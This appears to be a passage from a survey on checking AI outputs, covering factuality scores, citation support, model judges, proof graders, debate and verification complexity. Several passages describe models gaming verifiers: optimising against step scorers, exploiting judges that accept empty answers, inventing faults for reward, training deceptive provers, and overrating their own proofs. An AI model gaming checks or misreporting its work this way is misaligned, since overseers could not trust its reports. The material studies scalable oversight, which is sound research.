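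Some researchers use finer labels. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) separates claims that a source states outright from claims that a reader has to infer, such as the one about the ten missing days. It also labels claims on which the sources disagree.

The last step combines the verdicts. Min and colleagues score an answer y by the share of its claims that the source supports:

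f(y) = (number of supported claims in y) / (number of claims in y)

The calendar paragraph scores 2/4, or 0.5, although three of its four claims are true. A stricter rule accepts an answer only if every claim passes, so it would reject this one. A system can also delete only the claims that fall below a statistical threshold.

### Support by a source and truth

The claim about Lilius is true, but the entry doesn't support it. Conversely, if the entry misprinted Britain's date as 1700, the false claim would pass, and so would a faithful summary of the whole entry. The check compares an answer with a document, so it establishes truth only if the document is right.

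Min and colleagues deliberately define precision relative to a source that the user trusts. They assume that the source doesn't conflict with itself and that nobody would dispute whether it supports a claim. Biographies checked against Wikipedia fit these assumptions fairly well, but research reports often don't. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that a cited paper may support a sentence and still be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

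*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results, for 3,611 health questions. It measured how many of each summary's cited statements the cited pages supported, and scored the summary against criteria that physicians had written for the question. The two measures were unrelated overall (a rank correlation of 0.01), though they had a weak positive correlation of 0.06 among short questions. Summaries with no citations scored about as well as the others. The model may have written from what it learned in training and found matching pages afterwards, but the study could not test this. The scores also depended mostly on what the summaries left out, which would partly hide any link between support and truth.

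### From FActScore to current tools

Min and colleagues had three systems write biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check every claim against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies, 58.3% in ChatGPT's and 71.5% in those from the search-based PerplexityAI. When two people labelled the same claims, they agreed on 88 to 96% of them. The researchers also built an automated version, whose best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. Its verdicts on single claims were less reliable than these averages, in which wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out.

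SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, extended the method beyond biographies. It splits an answer into facts, rewrites vague references, drops facts it classifies as irrelevant to the question, and checks the rest with repeated Google searches. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), critics found that the relevance step also removes many claims that a checker could have verified. VeriScore, another 2024 tool, extracts only verifiable claims from the start, using the surrounding sentences as context.

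The main benchmark for the judging step is LLM-AggreFact, which pairs claims with documents and human labels. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* defines the target as support by an evidence document, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether claims are true. Tools are ranked by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of supported claims and the percentage of unsupported claims that a tool labels correctly. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists 77.4% for MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained for this task. By November 2026 the best published average was about 79.5%, so progress on this benchmark has been slow.

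Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe one of the two systems at that level, which their company sells. Two inexpensive models read every claim, and a stronger one joins unless both are confident that the document supports the claim. Evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree. On 29,320 test claims, averaged over 11 datasets, the system accepted 81.9% of the supported claims and rejected 77.2% of the unsupported ones. One of the inexpensive models alone accepted 89.1% and rejected 66.6%.

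Suppose 89% of an answer's claims have support, about the share Xu and colleagues found in Google's summaries. By the odds formula, about 97% of the claims GauntletScore accepts would then have support, but so would roughly two thirds of the claims it rejects.

Checkers score below 100% partly because of errors and ambiguities in the human labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that correcting wrong labels and removing ambiguous cases changed the ranking of four checkers with similar scores. Huang and colleagues re-examined the cases where their checker disagreed with the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and raised their estimate of the checker's accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. The estimate could hardly have fallen, because they re-examined only the disagreements.

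Research reports are harder to check than short documents. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written reports in their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists correctly judged 60.8% of the hidden claims. Four in five of the hidden claims contained planted errors, so the specialists must have accepted many false claims. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over three further rounds, in which they reviewed verdicts and reasons from AI checkers.

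On the resulting 621 test claims, SAFE reached 55.9% accuracy and VeriScore 52.5%. About 59% of the claims have support, so a tool that accepted every claim would have done slightly better than either. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, reads the whole report for context, summarises the documents it finds and then searches them for answers to detailed follow-up questions. It reached 83.4% with the same underlying model, GPT-4.1, and 87.2% with GPT-5. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the specialists had revised the labels after reading its arguments. It also costs more than the other two, at about $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, and a report can contain hundreds of claims. Checking ten related claims together cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

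### Whether citations support their sentences

AI search tools attach sources to their answers, so a checker can skip the search and open the cited page. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) defines two measures of how well citations support an answer's claims. Citation precision is the share of citations that at least partly support the claim they accompany, and citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. A claim without a citation therefore lowers recall but leaves precision unchanged.

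Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 AI Overviews on trending searches in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 checkable claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims: 7.0% appeared in no cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by one, and 1.4% were claims on which the pages disagreed. One Overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although its cited sources described a flight that loops around the Moon without entering orbit. The study's crawler could not read social media pages. If those pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

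Agnoli and colleagues found far less support, estimating that a cited page supported 56.7% of the 12,175 cited statements they could check (95% interval 45% to 69%). A model judged the statements, and the estimate corrects for its errors using 100 statements that people also checked. In one example, a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, and the summary advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual but had no citation, and counting these as unsupported too lowers the supported share to about 40%.

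The topic alone doesn't explain the difference, since Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of the claims in their small health category. Agnoli and colleagues asked longer questions, averaging 44 words, and used a stricter judging model. The units of comparison probably also mattered. Xu and colleagues checked small claims against every page that a summary cited, so a claim could pass even if its only support came from a page cited for another sentence. Agnoli and colleagues judged larger statements, which fail if any part lacks support.

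Deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, have done worse in some tests. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, the newest from early 2026, on 130 research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77% of the cited claims. For one open-source model, the pages supported 24%. A page can be on topic and still contradict the claim it is cited for. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, cited to a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one.

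More searching made the citations less reliable. As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links stayed valid and relevant throughout. The researchers suggest that the models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine.

The absolute rates are less certain. The software treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, which may be more than the model meant it to cover. A language model also judged whether the sources supported the claims. Leung and colleagues compared eight such judges with human-reviewed labels on 624 pairs of claims and citations, and agreement on factual support ranged from a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 to 0.70 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Other benchmarks give different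 figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one on which the cited pages supported 78% to 94% of claims, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

### Claims that lose their context

Splitting an answer into separate claims can change what they mean. Suppose an answer says that 15 October 1582 came directly after 4 October in the countries that adopted the Gregorian calendar immediately. If the checker drops the reference to those countries, the remaining claim is false for Britain, and the checker may reject a correct sentence. Adding context to a claim can also introduce something that wasn't in the original. *TriQua* (2026) found that VeriScore's claims were the easiest to understand alone but followed from the original text less often.

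*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduced Claimify, a tool that extracts claims from text and flags a sentence when the context doesn't settle which of several readings is right. In its tests, 99% of the extracted claims followed from the original text, but that figure doesn't measure how many facts the tool missed. Xu and colleagues had people inspect 1,379 claims that their own extractor had taken from 100 summaries. Only 24 of the claims were faulty, but the extractor had missed 273 other facts, about 17% of the total, and missed facts don't get checked.

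Checking a text in small pieces also makes a checker stricter. GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries of news articles, while a single model that read each summary whole caught 21. The gain came largely from isolating one wrong detail among several right ones. On claims from Wikipedia, GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the supported claims, against 88% for the single model, because it rejected fair paraphrases and claims that included a trivial detail missing from the source.

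### Missing evidence and copied errors

A claim can also fail because the checker didn't find the right text. *LLMpedia* (2026), a study of an encyclopedia written by a language model, reports that Wikipedia omits 43% of that encyclopedia's subjects. Even when the evidence exists, the checker may not read enough of it. SAFE and VeriScore judge claims from the short snippets that a search engine returns, and they accepted only 41% and 37% of the supported claims in the research reports. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a newer tool, FaStFact, that retrieves longer passages for this reason. Pages also change. Xu and colleagues found support for only 48% of claims about climate, mostly because weather pages had updated before the crawler reached them.

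Finding several sources that agree helps only if they are independent. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited it within a week, though most of the other topics they tried did not spread this way. A checker that searched the web for the concept would have found pages supporting it. GauntletScore rightly counts evidence with a common origin only once. However, its benchmark supplied one document per claim, so it could not test how well the system recognises copies.

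### What the answer leaves out

An answer can mislead by omission even when every claim in it is supported. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that covers her parents, her reign and her exclusion from the line of succession, but not how she returned to it and became queen. Sources support each sentence, so checking the sentences one by one would not reveal the omission.

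VeriScore tries to penalise thin answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives its formulas, in which S is the number of supported claims, A is the number of all claims and K is the number of correct claims that an answer in that field should contain:

precision = S / A

recall = min(S / K, 1)

The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. If K were 3 for the calendar question, the example paragraph would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.67 and a score of 0.57. But this recall only counts claims, so adding Gregory XIII's birthplace would raise it as much as adding the leap-year rule, which the user asked about and the paragraph leaves out.

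To detect an omission, a checker needs a list of what the answer should contain. Agnoli and colleagues used lists that physicians had written for each question, with a median of 12 criteria. The AI Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Even for accuracy, 89% of the lost points came from missing content and 11% from errors in the summaries.

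## Using language models as verifiers

It takes some understanding of the subject to judge what an answer leaves out, a proof written in ordinary English, or an hour of an agent's work at a command line. When no program can do this, developers usually use another language model as the verifier. The verifier can work from the question and answer alone, but it generally does better when it also has a correct solution, a marking scheme, or something similar to compare them with.

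### Scores, step scores and critiques

The simplest design is a classifier that takes a question and a finished solution and estimates the probability that the solution is correct. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2021 to pick the best of many attempts at each problem in school mathematics. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, call it an outcome reward model, because developers also use its scores as rewards in training. It learns only from whether final answers were right, so it can learn to approve bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Such a classifier can also be too strict. Gupta and Joshi describe one that accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

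A process reward model scores each step instead, and the lowest score or the product of the scores becomes the score for the whole solution. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) made this design well known and used the human labels in PRM800K. Labelling steps by hand is slow, so later versions automate it. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any completion reaches the right answer. These labels are noisy because a model can recover from a mistake. Step scorers also reward how an argument looks. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained a model against a step scorer and then rephrased its responses, and 43% of the gain in score disappeared.

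Most current verifiers write a critique before they give a verdict, and a reader can check the critique, unlike a bare number. The "generative verifiers" of 2024 worked this way and used the probability of the words in the verdict as their score. Reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, have since replaced them, including for scoring single steps of a solution.

If a correct answer is available, the verifier only has to compare the response with it. For *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model that reads a question, a reference answer and a response, and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "invalid". The last label covers responses that break off, repeat themselves endlessly or refuse to answer. The comparison still takes some judgement. For example, a formula equivalent to the reference answer is normally correct, but not if the question asked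 for the simplest form and the formula isn't in it.

A verifier that writes critiques can reach the right verdict for invented reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a verifier for mathematical proofs. The verifier lists the faults it finds and then gives a score of 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatal errors). At first, its training reward depended only on how close this score came to an expert's, so it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and naming a fault that wasn't there. The researchers therefore trained a second model to rate whether the faults in a critique exist and justify the score, and multiplied the reward by this rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores became no more accurate. Because the second model's ratings were used both to train the verifier and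 to measure its improvement, the rise would not reveal mistakes in the ratings.

### Scores that keep the verifier's uncertainty

When a language model judge scores an answer from 1 to 5, it computes a probability for each digit but normally reports only one digit. Suppose it scores two leap-year functions, one correct and one that tests only for divisibility by four. For the correct function, it assigns 70% probability to 5 and 30% to 4. For the faulty one, it assigns 50% to 5, 30% to 4 and 20% to 3. The most likely score is 5 for both, so the functions tie. The averages weighted by probability are 4.7 and 4.3, which rank the correct function higher.

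Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, built a verifier on this average. For a task x and an attempt τ, which is the full record of an agent's work, the score is

R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) · Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) · φ(v_g)

The possible score tokens are v₁ to v_G, and φ(v_g) is the number that token v_g represents. The verifier assigns probability p to that token when it judges the attempt by criterion c. The innermost sum is therefore the average score from the example. The other two sums average it over K repeated runs and C criteria. For coding tasks, the three criteria are whether the work meets every requirement, whether it produces the expected output, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.

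This applies uncertainty estimation to the verifier itself. The spread of probability over the score tokens measures the verifier's uncertainty, but an ordinary judge discards that spread.

Kwok and colleagues tested the method on pairs of attempts at command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench V2, with one successful and one failed attempt in each pair. An ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score 27% of the time, while the averaged scores never tied. The share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher rose from 73.1% with one score token to 77.5% with 20. Increasing the number of runs from one to 16 raised this share from 74.7% to 77.5%. Using all three criteria together gave 78.3%, compared with 76.4% for the best single criterion. Repetition averages out random variation but not consistent bias, so the gains shrank as the number of runs grew.

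In 100 comparisons of the same two attempts at one task, the ordinary judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. Averaging over the same five scores produced no ties, with 69 correct choices and 31 wrong ones. A 20-point scale produced 77 correct choices and 23 wrong ones. If a tie counts as half, the ordinary judge was right 56% of the time, so averaging improved accuracy. But the ordinary judge never preferred the wrong attempt, and a tie would at least have given a user a reason to look more closely.

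To choose among several attempts, the method rescales R to run from 0 to 1 and converts the difference between two scores into a preference:

P(i is better than j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_i − R_j)))

Two scores can differ by at most 1, so this value never exceeds 0.73. It can rank attempts, but it is not a calibrated probability. The verifier first compares the attempts in a ring, where each appears once as the first of a pair and once as the second. It then compares every attempt with the few leaders. With 20 attempts and three leaders, the two stages take 74 comparisons, while comparing every possible pair would take 190.

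On Terminal-Bench V2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of the tasks with one attempt each. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much older and cheaper model, chose one of five attempts at each task, the figure rose to 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1% with the same five attempts. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the verifier gained about three tasks out of a possible eight. The paper also reports that a perfect selector could reach 98.9%, but that figure pools attempts from every system on the public leaderboard. On SWE-bench Verified, the verifier raised the success rate from 76.1% to 78.2%, while a perfect selector would have reached 84.4%. On both benchmarks, the verifier missed most of the available improvement, even with all three kinds of averaging.

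### Models that grade written proofs

Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose are a demanding test for model verifiers, because one bad step can invalidate an otherwise sound proof. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gave five models 200 attempted proofs of Olympiad problems, along with correct solutions, and compared their pass/fail decisions with those of human experts. The models agreed with the experts on 80 to 88% of the proofs. Failing every proof would have given 72% agreement, because most of the proofs were bad. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 at a hundredth of the price.

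Grayzel then combined three cheap judges on the benchmark's full 1,000 proofs. The published figures imply these rates:

| Rule for passing a proof | TPR | TNR | Share of passed proofs that experts also passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three judges pass it | 0.91 | 0.84 | 74% |
| All three judges pass it | 0.78 | 0.93 | 86% |

By the odds formula, a unanimous pass multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by about 11, and a majority pass multiplies them by a little under 6. About one in seven of the proofs that passed unanimously was still incorrect.

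Without a correct solution to compare with, a judge has to find the errors unaided. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models this way in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* and measured balanced accuracies of 77 to 88%. When judges accepted flawed proofs, they often either restated the faulty step in their own words and approved it, or supplied a missing argument themselves and didn't count the gap as an error. One of the researchers' prompts makes use of this second tendency by asking the judge to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is more than trivial.

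Language models find it harder to assign exact grades than to make pass/fail decisions. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had models grade the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with the experts, even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without these aids, the best model reached 0.53. Some models also graded too generously, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview's grades averaging about 1.4 points too high.

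To improve grading, the researchers have the model write a defence of each of the eight possible grades. The same model then rates these defences repeatedly, with most of the ratings going to the grades that look most promising. This raised Gemini's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63, but the method requires a correct solution and a marking scheme.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports much better results on the 2026 edition of the same Olympiad. A jury of three models graded the solutions, and human reviewers changed almost none of the grades. Two differences between the studies probably explain much of the gap. The errors in the 2026 solutions were mistakes the answering models had made, while Ospanov and colleagues designed their errors to be subtle. The 2026 human grades also came from a review of the jury's work, so they were not independent of it.

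There is less evidence on research-level proofs. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, gives its verifier the known proof and four written criteria, such as tracking variables correctly and getting quantities exactly right. According to *TCSAlgBench* (2026), another benchmark in the field, this verifier was over 90% accurate on 100 proofs that experts had judged. *TCSAlgBench* uses three votes from GPT-5.5, which does not see a known proof, and warns that the 90% figure does not apply to this harder task. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that verifiers were weakest at detecting errors that appear only in the argument as a whole. GPT-5.5 made few reasoning errors in its own proofs but overlooked many when checking proofs.

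Stricter grading can reduce wrong acceptances without improving overall accuracy. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a checking procedure that cut wrong acceptances of written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5, but wrong rejections also rose, and overall agreement with human graders did not improve. For proofs in the form of code, agreement rose from 54% to 63%.

Researchers also check samples of the graders' work by hand. For *ComBench* (2026), a set of combinatorics problems, reviewers accepted 45 of 50 automatic grades, found four debatable and rejected one. In *GTBench* (2026), which covers graph theory, a model judge and human experts gave GPT-5 nearly the same overall score, 82% and 81%, but on some topics they disagreed about which kind of error was most common. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts confirmed 26 of the 29 errors that a judge had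 flagged. The other three were false alarms because the judge had compared the proofs with a longer one that covered an extra case and wrongly counted that case as missing. A reference solution usually helps a judge, but it can cause errors when a different proof is equally good.

Open problems have no reference solution. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that GPT models proposed proofs or counterexamples for 125 of 200 conjectures from recent papers, and a model then reviewed the proposals. The paper warns that the solver and the reviewer may make the same errors, so the fraction of proposals that passed review does not measure how many conjectures were solved.

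### What judges reward besides correctness

Language models that compare two answers often favour the one in a particular position, first or second, regardless of quality. Running each comparison in both orders cancels this bias. The ring method of Kwok and colleagues cancels it on average, with less computation.

Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer is sometimes a better one. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model judge gave credit for unfinished work, which favours long partial solutions. On 400 responses, whenever a small model judge and a strict symbolic checker disagreed, the judge had accepted the response and the checker had rejected it. However, when a stronger judge accepted responses that the checker rejected, most were correct answers that the checker could not read.

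Some judges accept answers with no content. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which the answer was only a single symbol or a generic opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted 81% of these on average and GPT-4o accepted 15%. Both are old models, but the weakness matters whenever developers use a judge to train a model, because the model tends to learn whatever the judge rewards.

Models may also prefer their own work. Epoch AI, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. General leniency can look like the same bias, as the 2026 Olympiad grades in *Beyond Benchmarks* show:

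| Writer of the proofs | Human score | Gemini 3.1 Pro's score | Claude Opus 4.6's score | GPT-5.4's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% |

Gemini overrated its own proofs by 11 percentage points, and Claude overrated its own by 12. But Gemini overrated Claude's proofs by 19 points, so these figures are better evidence of leniency than of self-preference. Leniency less easily explains Epoch AI's result, because a lenient judge would have overrated the human work too.

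Choosing a judge from another developer provides only limited independence. *OSReward* (2026) compared 27 judges of agents that operate computers. Agreement beyond chance was 0.73 between judges from the same model family and 0.71 between judges from different families, and the best judges struggled on the same cases. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges together provide about as much information as two independent votes.

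Written criteria do more to improve a judge, as long as they suit the task. *RefGrader* derives a separate marking scheme for each problem from its reference solution, which brought Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades closer to human ones, especially for partly correct proofs. In tests by Ospanov and colleagues, a reference solution and marking scheme also helped on average, although some smaller models did worse because they could not follow the solution. The wording of the prompt also matters a great deal. When Naik and colleagues used a prompt that told GPT-5.2 to check every step strictly, its balanced accuracy fell by 27 points because it rejected many correct proofs. Their best method for smaller models makes 12 calls with eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. This raised balanced accuracy by up to nine points.

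### Debate and solutions written to be checked

Some answers are too long or too difficult for any available judge to check alone. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers before a weaker judge, either a model or a person. One debater challenges a step in the other's argument, and the dispute narrows to that step, then to a step within it, until the judge can settle what remains. For example, if one model defends the faulty leap-year function, its opponent can name the year 1900, and the judge only has to check the function's output for that year.

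Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate before a judge in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), and supported the idea with an argument from complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time who reads a single written proof can settle problems in the class NP, roughly those whose solutions are quick to check. If the same judge watches two perfect debaters, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes questions such as which side wins certain board games with best play. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

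The guarantee for debate holds only if the judge decides the last small claim correctly and the honest debater finds the flaw in the opposing argument. The second condition may well fail, because a dishonest debater could build a long argument with an error that neither side can locate. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a form of debate in which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. Their proof assumes stability, roughly meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change the final answer.

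In experiments, debate has helped mainly when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues also tested tasks such as mathematics and coding. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

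Another approach trains the answering model to write solutions that a weaker verifier can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a strong model in two roles, rewarding it in the honest role for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier and in the deceptive role for wrong solutions that convinced it. They then retrained the verifier on solutions from both roles and repeated the cycle. As training went on, people with limited time judged the honest solutions more accurately and the deceptive ones less accurately. In theory, the verifier is reliable once the game reaches a suitable equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, but training is not guaranteed to reach one.

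Shao and colleagues also trained a proof writer against a verifier, but the writer started as a copy of the verifier, so the verifier was not a weaker model. The writer produced a proof and an assessment of it. The verifier's score for the proof counted for 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the assessment counted for 24%. Without this training, the writer tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. As the writer improved, the researchers used its hardest proofs to train the verifier. In the last two rounds, repeated automatic critiques replaced human labels entirely.

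For the hardest problems, the system revised its proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed 64 separate checks. Experts graded the results. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, the system scored 118 points out of 120, while the best human scored 90. For every problem it fully solved, the proof had passed all 64 checks, and on the others its critiques usually identified the real fault. The evaluation covered only 24 problems from three contests, too few to show how often a wrong proof would pass all 64 checks.

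## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

Using one language model to check another makes most sense if checking an answer is easier than producing it, as much of the field assumes. If a model could judge only the answers it could have produced itself, a verifier would seldom help a model of equal ability, and people could not check systems that know more than they do. Complexity theory supports this assumption for some problems. Experiments with language models support it for some tasks and contradict it for others.

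### Problems with short certificates

Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Trying each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions to reach 83, the first that works, while checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the numbers. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits in a fraction of a second, but no known method for ordinary computers can recover them from their product in a practical amount of time.

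The two factors are a certificate, a piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm an answer quickly. NP, which also appears in the theory of debate, is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A polynomial-time check takes a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it. Zhou and colleagues mention a similar certificate in optimisation. Someone who claims to have the cheapest delivery plan can sometimes supply a second set of numbers that proves no plan costs less.

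The definition of NP requires easy checking, so we can't infer anything from it about tasks that lack certificates. Even for problems in NP, it guarantees easy checking only when the answer is "yes". A completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but there may be no comparably short proof that a large, unsolvable puzzle has none.

Some tasks are easier to do than to check. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops. Checking that a program is secure is also hard in practice, because the program must withstand every attack and a reviewer may overlook one. Research reports, diagnoses and business plans also come without a short proof that a reviewer could check.

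Defenders of the assumption reply that users can refuse answers that are hard to check. If it isn't clear that a program will stop, a user can reject it and ask for a simpler one, and a reviewer who claims to have found a security flaw can prove it by carrying out the attack. This reply is strong when clear, checkable work exists and someone finds the flaws. It is weaker when whoever produced the answer is trying to hide a flaw, because a user who sees no problem can't tell whether there is one.

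Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out in *The Future of Facts* that researchers use the same phrase for quite different gaps between generating an answer and verifying it. The gap is computational in factoring, factual when a person recognises a name they couldn't recall, and aesthetic when a reader recognises good prose they couldn't write. Complexity theory applies only to the computational gap.

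### Generation as a yes-or-no question

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. To explain such errors, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* presents a theorem that relates generating an output to judging whether an output is valid.

It applies to base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, where a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Let V be the set of valid outputs and E the set of plausible errors, and assume the training text contains no errors. Let err be the probability that the model generates an error.

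Now use the model's probabilities to classify a set of test items. Half of the items come from the same distribution as the training text, so they are valid, and half are random picks from E. An item counts as "valid" if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of items that this rule classifies wrongly is err_iiv, short for "is it valid". The theorem states that

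err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid outputs divided by the number of possible errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ is the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to all outputs above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that those outputs make up.

δ therefore measures miscalibration at one threshold. If the model gives the outputs in A a total probability of 70%, and they make up 70% of the text, δ is zero. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, multiplying the probabilities of everything in A by a common factor and rescaling the rest to match would improve the model's fit to its training text.

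The proof starts by doubling err_iiv, which gives the share of valid text below the threshold plus the share of errors above it. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the model generates these errors at least as often as their share of E. A calibrated model must also place about as much of its own probability below the threshold as the share of valid text that falls there. Valid outputs can account for at most |V|/|E| of this probability, because there are |V| of them and each has at most 1/|E|, so the rest must fall on errors.

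Take a person whose birthday never appears in the training text. One date is valid and 364 are errors. With nothing to go on, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364. The rule therefore classes every date as invalid. It is right about all the errors and wrong about all the valid items, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0, and

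err ≥ 2 · 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 0.997

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 0.997.

A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If 90% of the training text about birthdays gives a date, such a model has a δ of 0.9, and the bound drops below zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. Their result applies to models that closely match their training text. They attribute the errors that remain after later training partly to tests that reward guessing.

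For facts that follow no pattern, they also derive a lower bound on the error rate from the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen once is a good estimate of the share never seen. The formal bound subtracts some small terms, which lowers the figure to about 18% with 100 million training examples and a δ of zero.

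The main bound is uninformative when a question has few possible wrong answers. For a true-or-false question, for example, |V|/|E| is 1. A separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions.

The theorem only partly supports the idea that generation is the harder task. It shows that a model will generate errors if its probabilities don't separate valid outputs from errors, but it guarantees nothing about what the model generates if they do. The test also uses random errors, whereas a verifier in practice has to check the errors that an answering model actually makes, which are usually more plausible.

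### How difficulty and model strength affect a check

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of a model's answers after a verifier filters them, minus their accuracy before. For verifiers that accept or reject each answer, this is essentially the same as Lu and colleagues' verifier gain.

How much checking improves accuracy depends on both the model that produces the answers and the model that checks them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the largest Qwen-2 model as the checker raised the smallest model's accuracy by 25 points but the largest model's own accuracy by only 2.

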